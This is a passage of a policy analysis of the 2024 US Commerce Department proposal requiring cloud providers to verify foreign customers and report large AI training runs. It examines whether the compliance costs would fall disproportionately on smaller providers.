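# Do know-your-customer rules for AI training unfairly burden smaller cloud providers?

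## What the 2024 proposal required and what became of it

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which banks have followed for decades, require a business to establish who its customers are before serving them. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing power, partly so that the government would learn when foreigners used American machines to train large AI models. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs US export controls. Trade groups objected that the cost would fall hardest on smaller providers. The Department had considered exempting small firms but rejected the idea on national security grounds.

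The proposal concerned infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a provider rents out processing, storage or network capacity and the customer decides what software to run on it. A web shop can rent part of one machine for a few dollars a month, and an AI developer can rent thousands of specialized chips. Many customers buy directly from the company that runs the machines, but others buy through a reseller, so the original provider may not know who is using its computers.

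When the Department asked in 2021 what identifying information cloud providers collected before opening an account, commenters reported no common practice, though most providers asked for an email address and a means of payment. In announcing its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to KYC requirements in other industries, where they help firms spot fraud, theft and support for terrorism.

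### Two executive orders, two worries

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to address cyberattacks, not AI training. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, foreign hackers rent American servers for espionage, data theft or attacks on critical infrastructure, then move to new servers before investigators can trace them. Foreign resellers make this easier because some keep no record of their customers. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders, while avoiding an "undue burden" on providers. The Department asked for early comments in September 2021, received 21, and issued a proposal two years and four months later.

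President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI, on 30 October 2023. Under two of its provisions, cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and to make sure that their foreign resellers verified customers' identities too.

The Department put both orders into a single rule, so the rule contains both a measure against anonymous hackers, who may need only one cheap server, and one about AI training on a very large scale. The two parts would affect quite different companies, and much of the later argument about small providers depends on which part people have in mind.

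### Who would have to identify whom

The definition of an IaaS product covers any offering, including free trials, that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" on which customers can run software of their choosing. It includes both virtual servers and whole machines rented to one customer. The Department also meant to include content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their visitors), proxy services and domain name resolution, but not domain name registration. The definition does not depend on AI use, account size or the size of the provider.

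Any US person offering such a product, including a reseller, would be a provider with its own duties, but foreign subsidiaries of American companies would not.

Each provider would write and follow a procedure for identifying its customers, called a customer identification program (CIP). At a minimum, it would collect each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, and telephone number, and the IP addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account. The Department left out national identification numbers, which it thought would be unduly burdensome to check.

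The proposal is unclear about which customers would have to hand over these details. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes collecting the minimum data from all prospective customers, including Americans, but the draft regulation lists the items only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. The difference may matter little in practice, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone something, and the draft would require it to use reasonable due diligence on anyone who claimed to be a US person. Even a provider with few foreign customers would therefore need some kind of check when customers sign up.

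The verification requirement would apply to foreign customers. Before opening an account, the provider would have to form a reasonable belief that it knew the customer's true identity, using documents, other methods or both. It could design the procedure to suit its own size, products and risks. The duty would extend to beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least 25 percent of it, so the rule would also cover some American companies. A Delaware startup, for example, would fall within it if one founder were a Canadian living in Toronto with a 30 percent stake. The CIP would also have to specify when a failed verification would lead the provider to refuse an account, allow access under closer monitoring, or close the account.

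Providers would keep the resulting records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and restrict access to them.

Then came the paperwork owed to the government. Every provider would file a certification form when it set up its CIP and renew it each year. The form would cover:

- how the provider verifies identities and detects malicious activity
- how many customers it has, and how many employees work on IaaS
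- the names of all its foreign resellers
- every foreign account it had failed to verify, with the date on which it would cut that account off

A new provider would have to file before opening its first foreign account. The Department could demand a copy of any provider's customer identification program within ten days, assess compliance and request audits. It expected to give companies about a year to comply after a final rule.

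A provider could do business only with foreign resellers that ran their own CIPs, and it would have to collect their certifications and pass them on. If it learned that a reseller had not fixed a failing, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. A US company that was only a reseller could adopt its supplier's CIP instead of creating its own, if the supplier agreed.

The Secretary of Commerce could impose "special measures" that banned or restricted accounts for particular foreign persons or for customers in particular countries. The Secretary could also exempt a provider with an approved anti-abuse program from the CIP duties, but not from the duty to report AI training.

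### The AI training report

The reporting duty was much narrower. A provider would have to file an AI training report when it had "knowledge" of a deal by or for a foreign person that led, or might lead, to the training of a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Those capabilities include finding software vulnerabilities, running denial-of-service attacks and generating disinformation.

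The Department did not specify what size counted as "large." It planned to publish the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules that it would update as the technology changed. It mentioned one possible condition, a compute threshold (an amount of computing power above which the duty applies). Commenters therefore had to judge the duty without knowing how many training runs it would cover.

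An initial report would be due within 15 days. It would identify the customer and give the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's arrangements for protecting the finished model from theft. A foreign reseller would report to its US provider, which would have 30 days from the transaction to forward the report. In one example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an American company invests in a foreign AI developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The company would have to report once it had reason to believe that the developer would spend the credits on a covered model. In another, a company uses its own equipment in somebody else's building to train a model for a foreign client. That company, rather than the landlord, would have to report.

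In the proposal, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, as it does in the Department's export regulations. Officials could infer that awareness from a provider's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. On its face, this standard would not oblige a provider to inspect what every customer runs, but a provider would take a risk by ignoring a foreign customer that rented thousands of AI chips for three months.

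Two details would give providers reason to monitor more actively, though. On the certification form, every provider would have to describe the tools it uses to detect a covered training run, even if it had never hosted one. The 15-day reporting period would also run from either the transaction or when the provider learned of it, so it is not entirely clear whether a provider could be late with a report it did not know it owed.

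Most small hosts, such as companies that rent modest virtual servers to web developers, would have had to meet the full customer identification requirements but would probably never have filed an AI training report.

Both duties would carry the same penalties. A civil penalty could reach $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A willful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. These maximums do not vary with the size of the firm.

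### From proposal to dormancy

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Some commenters wanted the Department to drop the disclosure requirements altogether and others asked for a narrower scope, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The firm still expected a final rule, but the Department does not seem to have issued one. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a public policy tracker, shows no step after the close of comments.

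On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Order 14110, which contained the presidential instruction for both the AI training report and the requirement that foreign resellers run CIPs. The duty of US providers to verify their own foreign customers comes from Order 13984, an earlier Trump order that the revocation did not affect. If that order still stands, as it appears to, the Department could finish the identity half of the rule separately.

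Order 13984 mentions sub-lessees as well as lessees, so a lighter duty to identify resellers' customers might survive. The draft regulation cites Order 13984 and the emergency-powers statutes as its legal authority, but not Biden's Order 14110, so the Department might argue that the AI training report never depended on Biden's order. That argument looks weak, since the preamble traces the report only to Order 14110. A new executive order would be a surer way to revive the report.

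The Department of Commerce has shown little interest in reviving the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy of the rule, lists it as proposed and not enacted. The Department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 names three leading projects for BIS, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. The cloud identity rule is not among them.

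A fuller list underlies the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), the August notice of rules under development between November 2025 and October 2026. Kreinik's *Commerce Department Publishes Rulemaking Docket* (2026), a law-firm note on the new agenda, highlights planned rules on AI chips and supercomputers and does not mention cloud customers. Neither the priorities statement nor Kreinik's note is exhaustive, so the absence of the cloud-customer rule (RIN 0694-AJ35) does not prove that the Department has formally withdrawn it. The rule is probably best described as dormant. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed rented computing power in a separate export rule about overseas data centers, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

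### What "unfair burden" can mean

No company has ever had to comply with the 2024 proposal, so the dispute over its fairness is about predicted costs. People also tend to treat several different complaints in that dispute as one.

The most common complaint is that compliance would take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Someone has to read the rule, write a Customer Identification Program (CIP) and certify it every year, whether the provider has a hundred customers or a million. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to analyze how a proposed rule would affect small entities, and the Department's cost estimates form part of that analysis. Testing the complaint requires comparing costs per firm with the revenue of firms of different sizes. Showing that it is true would not settle much on its own, because almost any fixed requirement has this effect, including fire regulations,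 which cost a corner restaurant proportionally more than a hotel chain.

A provider might instead object that its costs are out of proportion to the risk it poses. A host without large clusters of AI chips cannot train a large model, so checks meant to catch such training would be wasted on it. But the same host may be very useful to a hacker. The objection is therefore much stronger against AI-related duties than against identity checks aimed at cyberattacks. The relevant evidence is where abuse happens and who owns the hardware.

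Higher costs, even disproportionate ones, harm competition only if they change who stays in the market. Small providers could turn away foreign customers, new companies might never start, or customers could move to the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Customers might also move to foreign providers, but that would hurt American companies of every size. The proposal would require the Secretary to consider, before choosing a special measure, whether it would put US providers at a "significant competitive disadvantage". The Department proposed no such test for the routine duty to identify customers.

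## The case that smaller providers would bear more of the cost

Critics of the 2024 proposal argued that much of the compliance cost is fixed, that small firms could not avoid it, and that customers would therefore move to the hyperscalers. The Department's own figures support the point about fixed costs, although the size of those costs is very uncertain. There is much less evidence that the hyperscalers would gain customers.

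The i2Coalition, a trade association for companies that run the internet's underlying services, makes the fullest version of this case in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). It argued that most providers collect only what they need to take payment. To verify identities, they would have to hire an outside vendor, rebuild sign-up around its checks, and store sensitive records securely for years. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a customer identification program (CIP). Large companies might manage this in time, at great expense, but smaller ones have fewer lawyers, engineers and compliance staff to assign to it.

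The i2Coalition can reasonably speak for smaller providers. It says most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses, and its more than 100 member brands include web hosts, data centers, domain registrars and cloud providers. However, one company may own several brands, and the Department meant to exclude domain registration from the rule.

Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include global cloud companies, made a similar argument without figures. Voci wrote that small providers already struggle to pay for fraud detection and log analysis, and that a customer identification program (CIP) would take money from that work. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) objected mainly on privacy grounds and did not discuss small providers separately, but it warned that thousands of providers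 would hold personal data that hackers could steal. Protecting such data costs money, and a small firm has fewer customers to spread that cost over.

These are all associations speaking for others, and the only cost figure from an individual company is anonymous.

### The Department's estimate

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the Department did not know how many firms the rule would cover. For the low estimate, it counted 25 core providers and expected 20 of them to need a new customer identification program. For the high estimate, it counted 1,837 firms because it added every company that the Census Bureau classes as a telecommunications reseller, even though it thought most of them sold no cloud services. The estimated cost per firm varies less, from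 about $14,000 to about $93,000 a year.

The compliance work is all staff time. The Department allowed an operations manager 80 hours to design a CIP, 20 minutes (about $39) to check each new account, and 20 to 80 hours for each update, which a lawyer would then review. It assumed that each firm would have 100 to 1,000 new accounts to check a year. In its paperwork estimate, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected the average firm to spend 274 hours, or about seven working weeks, learning the rule and setting up and implementing a CIP. That much of one manager's time would be a significant burden for a web host with five employees but a negligible one for a hyperscaler.

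Very little of the estimated cost comes from AI reporting. The Department grouped AI training reports with the paperwork from foreign resellers, and together they make up only about 9 percent of the total at either end of the range. Most of what a small provider would pay under the rule is for checking identities to deter hackers.

### What it means for a small provider

The Department did not calculate how the burden would vary with a firm's size, but its high estimate allows a rough comparison. Checks on new accounts make up $71.5 million of the $171.7 million total. The remaining $100.2 million does not depend on the number of accounts and comes to about $54,500 for each of the 1,837 firms. At that amount, a provider with 100 new accounts a year would pay $545 per account in fixed costs, while one with 100,000 would pay 55 cents.

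That comparison exaggerates the difference, because both providers would also pay $39 for every check.

| New accounts a year | Fixed cost per account | Cost of each check | Total per account | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $545.33 | $38.94 | $584.27 | $58,400 |
| 1,000 | $54.53 | $38.94 | $93.47 | $93,500 |
| 10,000 | $5.45 | $38.94 | $44.39 | $444,000 |
| 100,000 | $0.55 | $38.94 | $39.49 | $3.9 million |

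On these assumptions, the smallest provider pays about 15 times as much per account as the largest, not 1,000 times. But the last two rows cover far more than the 1,000 accounts the Department considered. A very large provider would probably automate its checks and pay less than $39 per check, which would widen the gap again.

The fixed costs could also vary between firms. Nearly three-quarters of them, $39,624 per firm, pay for three updates to the CIP a year, and the Department expected the time for each update to depend on the complexity of the business, its customers and the threats it faced. A small host that sells one kind of server might need only one short update, which the Department priced at $4,872. If that host had no foreign resellers or AI training to report, its fixed costs would be about $8,100 a year on the low assumptions throughout and about $44,700 on the high ones.

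If the host had 100 new foreign customers a year and revenue of $1 million, compliance would cost it between 1.2 and 4.9 percent of its revenue. A provider 1,000 times larger on both measures would pay about 0.4 percent under either set of assumptions. Even on the government's numbers, the small firm would spend three to twelve times as large a share of its revenue as the large firm.

The burden also depends on how much each customer spends. A specialized AI cloud with 100 new customers, each spending $1 million a year, could easily absorb $584 per customer. For a host whose customers pay $5 a month, the $39 check alone would use up almost eight months of a new customer's payments, whatever the host's size. The rule would probably be hardest on low-priced hosts, not all of which are small.

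### Which estimates to believe

The i2Coalition member's $1 million is about 100 times the $9,440 that the Department allowed for designing a CIP. The Department budgeted only for a manager's time to write a procedure, whereas the i2Coalition member was also thinking of the software needed to carry it out. The Department mentioned secure record-keeping but budgeted nothing for engineers or a verification vendor. Its figure is almost certainly too low for a provider that does not already verify its customers.

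Spread over ten years, as the Department spread its own start-up costs, $1 million comes to about $133,000 a year, more than twice the average fixed cost in the Department's high estimate. But the i2Coalition did not name the member, break the figure down or say how small a "smaller" company was. A host with $1 million in annual revenue would find a cheaper method or stop selling to foreigners rather than spend a full year's revenue on identity checks. The estimate is more believable for a mid-sized provider with several products and its own engineering team.

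The banking figures the i2Coalition cited are less useful. They come from a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Almost all of the banks had 500 to 3,000 full-time KYC staff, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even a bank with 500 KYC staff and 4,000 reviews a month would complete only eight per employee. Reviews that slow must involve far more than checking who is renting a virtual server. The survey also covered banks large enough to have hundreds of KYC staff, so it cannot show how costs differ between large and small firms.

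The argument about fixed costs would be weaker if each check were very expensive. At $500 each, checks would cost a provider with 100,000 new accounts a year $50 million annually, and the companies with the most customers would pay most of the industry's bill. The i2Coalition may be right that compliance would cost much more than the Department thought, but whether small firms would suffer disproportionately depends on which costs are higher, because engineering and legal costs would hurt them more than the price of each check.

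The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), another trade group, also based its estimate on banking. It calculated that American banks had spent 5.2 percent of their revenue on KYC in 2019 and applied that percentage to the US IaaS industry's $48.6 billion revenue. The result was $2.5 billion a year, almost 15 times the Department's high estimate. SIIA used this figure to argue that the burden would be "particularly acute" for small and medium-sized companies, but a calculation that assumes the same percentage for every firm cannot support that conclusion. Banks also have to monitor and report suspicious transactions, which the cloud proposal would not require in the same form.

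Voci argued that the government should not compare KYC for cloud providers with KYC in banking, but also cited the large compliance teams at financial institutions as a sign of what cloud providers would face. If banking is a poor guide to whether the checks would work, it is probably a poor guide to their cost as well.

The i2Coalition also disputed the number of firms, arguing that the rule fitted a different Census category, for hosting and data processing, which has more than 17,000 companies. At the Department's highest cost per firm, 17,000 companies would together pay about $1.6 billion a year. But not all of them rent out infrastructure, and counting more firms raises the total cost without raising the cost to each firm. The Department did acknowledge that it could not tell how many small businesses were in the IaaS market.

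The SEC and FinCEN faced a similar complaint in 2024 over a proposed rule on identity checks by investment advisers. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Submits Comments on SEC and FinCEN Joint Proposed Rule* (2024), only 389 advisers counted as small under the size standard the agencies used, compared with more than 17,000 under the Small Business Administration's standard. An agency that undercounts small firms may also underestimate the total harm to them.

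### Legal uncertainty

The i2Coalition's most persuasive point may be about the cost of working out how much checking is enough, which the Department barely included in its estimate. The draft did not set a standard, so the freedom to design a procedure around one's own risks may help small firms less than it appears to. For example, a provider would not know what evidence would let it treat a customer as American, even if its service had very little computing power and was unlikely to attract hackers. It also would not know whether it could rely on what a company said about its owners.

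According to the i2Coalition, providers with money would respond by checking too much, while those without it "will have to operate under constant legal uncertainty." A single violation could bring a civil penalty of $250,000 or more, so a small firm would have good reason to pay for legal advice. The Department's estimate included ten hours of a lawyer's time for reading the rule and none for designing the first CIP. Legal advice is also a fixed cost, since what counts as adequate verification is much the same for 100 customers as for 100,000.

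The AI training report would add to the uncertainty. The i2Coalition wrote that infrastructure providers generally cannot see what their customers run and do not employ people who could judge whether a model met the Department's technical conditions. A host with no AI chips could probably ignore this problem, but a small company that rents out large clusters might have to ask outside lawyers and AI specialists about deals that a hyperscaler could refer to its own staff.

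Still, vague wording can help small companies. A detailed list of required documents would be clearer, but it might force a small host to buy a verification system it could otherwise do without. Better guidance would address the complaint about vagueness and help small firms without exempting them from the rules.

### Could small firms avoid the cost?

The Department assumed in its estimate that every company would write and maintain its own CIP. Domestic resellers could avoid some of the design work by adopting a supplier's program, but the supplier might want to see their customer records, which resellers guard closely. The i2Coalition warned that sharing those records could harm a reseller's business. The risk is greatest where the supplier also sells directly to the public, since it could then approach the reseller's customers itself.

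A provider could also ask for an exemption by setting up an approved program to detect and prevent abuse. The i2Coalition thought this would probably be more work than a CIP because the draft's requirements were extensive and vague. Voci worried that small businesses would have to pay for both programs while they waited for a decision. The exemption might be more practical if small hosts could qualify as a group, since each would pay only part of the fixed cost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes a study with the Cyber Threat Alliance of ways to set up such programs, including a "consortium" approach. The draft did not explain how a group could qualify.

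A small provider can turn some of its fixed costs into variable ones by using an outside verification service that charges by the check, much as a small shop pays a card processor instead of building a payment system. The i2Coalition expected providers to need such vendors, but pointed out that someone would still have to connect the vendor's system to the sign-up process, which would take much of the engineering time. The $1 million estimate would become less convincing as those connections became more standardized.

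Finally, a small provider could stop serving foreign customers. It would still bear the cost of working out who was foreign, and it would lose the revenue from those customers, but this might be sensible for a firm with only a few of them.

### Would the hyperscalers gain?

The trade groups mostly worried that customers would leave American cloud services. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), eleven associations, including the i2Coalition, SIIA and the US Chamber of Commerce, warned that the rule could discourage international customers from using American services. They made no separate argument about small firms. SIIA expected some customers to move to foreign providers or to their own machines, and the Consumer Choice Center expected even Americans to leave domestic services. Hyperscalers would also lose customers this way.

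A customer who dislikes identity checks could not avoid them by moving from a small American host to Amazon Web Services, which would have to do the same checks. The hyperscalers would gain mainly if small providers closed, turned away foreign customers, or never started. They are less likely to gain from small providers raising prices, at least to cover the fixed costs of the rules, because those costs do not make it more expensive to serve an additional customer.

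It is hard to say how much market share might shift. The Department judged that four large providers already dominated the IaaS market, but it did not estimate how the rule would affect their position. Trade groups that include large cloud companies also opposed the proposal, which is weak evidence that those companies did not expect to profit from it. They may have cared more about losing customers in Europe than about gaining a few from small rivals at home.

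The hyperscalers seem most likely to benefit if smaller providers turn foreign customers away. A small host with 20 foreign customers might decide they were not worth the trouble, and some of them would then sign up with a larger American provider. Whether smaller providers would close depends much more on whose cost estimate is right. An established business would rarely shut down over $12,000 a year, roughly what the small host in the earlier example would pay under the low assumptions. An upfront bill of $1 million could well stop a new company from entering the market.

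The danger looks smaller in the market for AI training. A new company entering it must already buy or lease very expensive chips, and will probably sell to relatively few customers who spend a lot. Even the estimated $1 million would add only modestly to its costs. The fixed costs are a much greater threat to small general-purpose hosts.

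## The case for covering providers of every size

US law required the Department of Commerce to consider alternatives that would be easier on small firms. The Department considered exempting them and dismissed the idea in two sentences. Its Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that leaving small entities out "would not achieve the national security objectives" of the two executive orders, because it could let attackers strike "the entire network" and endanger critical infrastructure. The warning is worded a little oddly, since it refers to small entities' "unregulated access" to cloud services, as if they were the customers. The Bureau presumably meant that an attacker can do as much harm from a small provider's servers as from a large one's.

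A stronger argument is that if only the larger companies checked identities, an attacker who lost a server at one of them could rent the next from an exempt host. The Department was already worried that hackers move quickly from one rented server to the next. They open accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*. The Department never said that attackers would switch to exempt hosts, but it is the obvious move for anyone who wants to stay anonymous.

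Market share is a poor guide to where hackers would go, so a rule covering only the four large providers that dominate the market, in the Department's view, might not be enough. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) puts the share of the three largest American companies at about two-thirds of a $180 billion global market. But an attacker may need only one server, so a few dozen exempt hosts with a tiny share of the market could probably rent servers to most of the attackers who wanted to avoid checks.

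An exemption for small providers would also have excluded most of the companies in the Department's high estimate. Of those 1,837 companies, 1,791 were telecommunications resellers with no more than 500 employees, which makes them small businesses under the official standard for that industry. The Department could not say how many of these resellers sold cloud services, so it did not know how large a gap an exemption would leave or how many small firms would have to comply without one.

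The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives that advises the White House, opposed the Department's plan, but some of its findings support the Department's case. In *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), NSTAC found that small and mid-size providers do not always have protections against common abuse, partly because of the cost. Some of the experts who briefed the committee said that hackers target resellers because their security may be weaker. However, its examples of small and medium hosting companies were GoDaddy and Rackspace, neither of which is small. Identity checks also would not fix every weakness, since a hacker who breaks into an existing customer's account never has to sign up.

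### What the Department offered instead

The Department proposed several ways to lighten the load, none of which depended on a firm's size alone.

Each provider could fit its customer identification program (CIP) to its own risks. If officials inspected a program and found it inadequate, they would have to tell the provider what was wrong and give it a reasonable time to fix it. The i2Coalition's objection that a provider would not learn whether the Department accepted its judgment until it was too late is therefore somewhat overstated. But the draft does not state that fixing the problem would protect the provider from a penalty, and a small firm would want that protection in writing.

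US resellers could adopt their supplier's CIP, if the supplier agreed. Apart from the worry about sharing customer lists, the i2Coalition pointed out that the two companies often hold different information. The reseller may take the payments and know the customers, while the owner of the machines never deals with them, so the supplier's CIP might not suit the reseller. A supplier that won an exemption might also have no CIP for its resellers to adopt, and the draft does not clearly extend the exemption to them. The i2Coalition asked the Department to extend it.

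The Department dropped Order 13984's idea of having providers collect and verify national identification numbers. Providers would avoid handling some very sensitive data, but they would still have to verify each foreign customer's identity. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that this usually means checking documents by hand, because few countries have widely available electronic identification. The documents would arrive remotely, in many languages, at companies with little experience of spotting forgeries. A small host could hire a vendor to check them, but dropping the ID number would probably not make the vendor much cheaper.

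Companies would have about a year to comply. A small provider that needed a full year of engineering work, as one i2Coalition member predicted, would have no room for delay. The i2Coalition asked for more time, which would help with the initial work but would not reduce the annual costs.

The last offer was an exemption from the CIP for providers that were already good at stopping abuse. To qualify, a provider would need a program, approved by its board or a senior manager, that identified "red flags" such as unusual account activity or a complaint from a victim. The provider would have to watch for these and respond, perhaps by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying law enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators and whether it had joined a consortium for sharing threat data, which would lend tools and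 expertise to smaller members.

The i2Coalition liked the principle but feared that such a program would be more work than a CIP. That fear was plausible, because one of the red flags is suspicious identity evidence, which a provider can notice only if it already collects identity evidence. The draft sets no deadline for deciding on an exemption and no clear standard for approving one. It also lets the Department revoke an exemption at any time and gives the provider no right of appeal. ITIF feared that officials could grant and withdraw exemptions arbitrarily.

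Since nobody would have to apply, the exemption could not make a provider worse off. The main objection is that it would do little for the firms that most need relief, and for very small hosts this seems right. Before deciding on an application, even from a five-person web host, the Secretary would consult the heads of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the country's top intelligence official. The Department also estimated that reviewing notifications would cost the government $409,200, which at its own hourly rate would pay for 4,000 hours, or only about two full-time employees.

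NSTAC had more sensibly suggested that government and industry agree on the best ways to prevent abuse, and on how to help smaller providers pay for them, before the Department required anyone to collect identity data. The Department could then have used those practices as the test for an exemption. It instead proposed the exemption first and asked commenters whether suitable practices existed.

ITIF would have reversed the arrangement by broadly exempting companies committed to good security and placing extra duties on those that did too little. Careful small providers would then not have to apply for an exemption. But the Department would first have to find the careless providers, which would be difficult because it could not even count the small ones.

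### Do identity checks reduce abuse?

If identity checks do not work, providers of every size would be paying for nothing. NSTAC concluded in September 2023 that making providers verify foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. Its briefers said that the most dangerous attackers, such as those backed by governments, were the most likely to get around the checks. They could pose as Americans by using American internet addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses, or take over someone else's account. Criminals already do a busy trade in stolen cloud credentials, often for dormant accounts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*.

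These are good reasons for doubt, but NSTAC had little evidence on how much the checks would achieve. It relied on briefings from people whose opinions were mixed. Some government officials expected KYC to improve threat monitoring by standardizing the data that providers collect, while another had no data on whether it would be useful. The committee heard of no rigorous studies of the tradeoffs and could not obtain data to compare cloud providers with banks. It said this lack of information made it difficult to estimate the value of possible solutions, yet it gave a confident verdict on KYC.

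The i2Coalition treated that verdict as close to decisive, and wrote that NSTAC had reached it "given the lack of reliable data". But a lack of data is a reason to be unsure whether the checks work, not evidence that they fail.

NSTAC was also judging a slightly different plan, which required providers to collect national identification information. The Department later dropped that requirement, which probably made the checks less intrusive but no harder to fool. But briefers also complained that the plan did not clearly cover the customers of foreign resellers, who often cause the trouble, and the 2024 proposal did cover them.

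The committee's membership is another reason for some caution. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote the report with Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*, and Amazon would have had to comply with the rule. An Amazon spokesperson replied that Schmidt had acted as a member of the committee, which approved the recommendations unanimously. Mark Montgomery, a former director of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which studied US cyber policy, called the report disappointing and questioned whether the industry wanted higher standards. He may be right about the industry's motives, but they are not evidence of whether identity checks at sign-up would catch hackers.

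ITIF made the cost-benefit objection most directly. It argued that the government had published too little about how attackers use American cloud services to justify the rule's cost, and that compliance would divert money from work that does find hackers. Its main example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used valid accounts and stayed inside some victims' systems for at least five years. This example shows that some attackers have other ways in, but it is much weaker evidence about attackers who rent servers, the group the rule was meant for.

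The Department could not answer the cost-benefit objection with numbers because, by its own admission, it could not calculate how many attacks targeted the industry or put a precise value on the rule's benefits. On its high cost estimate, the rule would have to prevent about $172 million of damage a year to pay for itself. That amount is not outlandish for a national cybersecurity rule, but nobody has shown that the checks would prevent that much damage. Michael Daniel, who leads the nonprofit Cyber Threat Alliance, told The Record that the expense might be justified but asked whether there were cheaper ways to find malicious accounts.

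Records can help investigators even when a check does not stop an attack, and this is the best reply to the skeptics. Helping investigators is also one of the draft regulation's stated purposes. A hacker who signs up with a false name still leaves a payment method, an email address and a set of internet addresses, any of which might link the account to another one. Attackers abandon their servers quickly, so the provider's records may be all that is left by the time the police arrive. Needing a new identity and means of payment for every new server would also slow attackers a little.

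ITIF doubted that the records would be much use, since what investigators need varies from case to case. Many providers already keep some of this information, so the rule would add most where a host or reseller keeps almost nothing. That is a fairly good argument for covering small providers, though it supports making them keep basic records more than it supports making them verify documents and trace every foreign owner of a customer.

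Displacement is also a problem for the Department. If hackers can move from a large American host to a small one, they can also move to a foreign one, and NSTAC's briefers expected some to choose hosts that would not cooperate with the United States. Pushing them abroad could still help, because foreign hackers rent American servers partly to make their traffic look domestic, and they would lose that advantage. But some agencies would find them harder to pursue there. NSTAC noted that the effect would depend on whether an agency relied on American legal process or collected intelligence overseas.

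Other security policies may push criminals toward legitimate hosts. National Security Agency guidance on "bulletproof" hosts, which knowingly serve criminals, urges internet companies to block malicious traffic and "force cybercriminals onto legitimate infrastructure". The more this succeeds, the more important it is for ordinary hosts, including small ones, to know who their customers are.

### One cheap server or thousands of chips

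The only reason the Department gave for refusing to exempt small firms concerned cyberattacks. That reason does not apply to training large AI models, because a small web host's spare capacity is useless for it. A foreign AI developer turned away by a hyperscaler would need another provider with a large cluster of AI chips. The Department could have excused hosts without such clusters from the AI paperwork with almost no loss of security.

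An exemption based on the number of employees would be a bad idea for AI training, because a company with 50 employees can own thousands of chips. Allison and Triolo describe a loophole in the export controls of the time, which barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips directly to Chinese companies but let those companies rent them through the cloud. If a know-your-customer rule had covered only the largest providers, those companies would naturally have gone to a smaller AI cloud.

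Identity checks may also work better on AI developers than on hackers. A stolen account is a poor way to train a large model, since the real owner would soon notice the bill. Large deals usually involve contracts and sales staff, so a provider has more chances to ask who is buying. The i2Coalition is right that providers generally cannot see what their customers run, but Allison and Triolo point out that providers can see when a customer uses a great deal of computing power. Providers would probably have to rely on the customer for details of the training itself.

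A determined buyer could still keep a training run just below the government's threshold or hide behind shell companies, as ITIF expected hackers to do. But Allison and Triolo thought officials could argue that the AI rules would at first affect only a few foreign companies. Thoroughly checking a few very large customers is much easier than checking everyone who rents a $5 server.

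## Proposals to scale the duties to risk or computing power, and the 2026 export rule

A lighter rule for small providers could depend on the firm's size, on what it sells and to whom, or on how much computing power a customer uses. The Department rejected using firm size, and size is also a poor measure of risk. The more detailed proposals used the other two criteria.

### Exempting products instead of firms

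The i2Coalition wanted the Department to withdraw the proposal. Failing that, it asked for safe harbors, meaning written descriptions of steps that would guarantee a provider's compliance. A provider would be eligible if its policies or customer agreements let it suspend anyone it had reason to suspect of illegal activity.

The broadest safe harbor would exempt mass-market products from customer identification. The i2Coalition defined these as products designed and priced for, and marketed mainly to, individuals and small or medium-sized businesses. A hyperscaler's cheapest virtual servers would probably qualify, as would a tiny web host's, but the web host would gain more because it may sell nothing else.

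For other products, providers could mostly take customers at their word:

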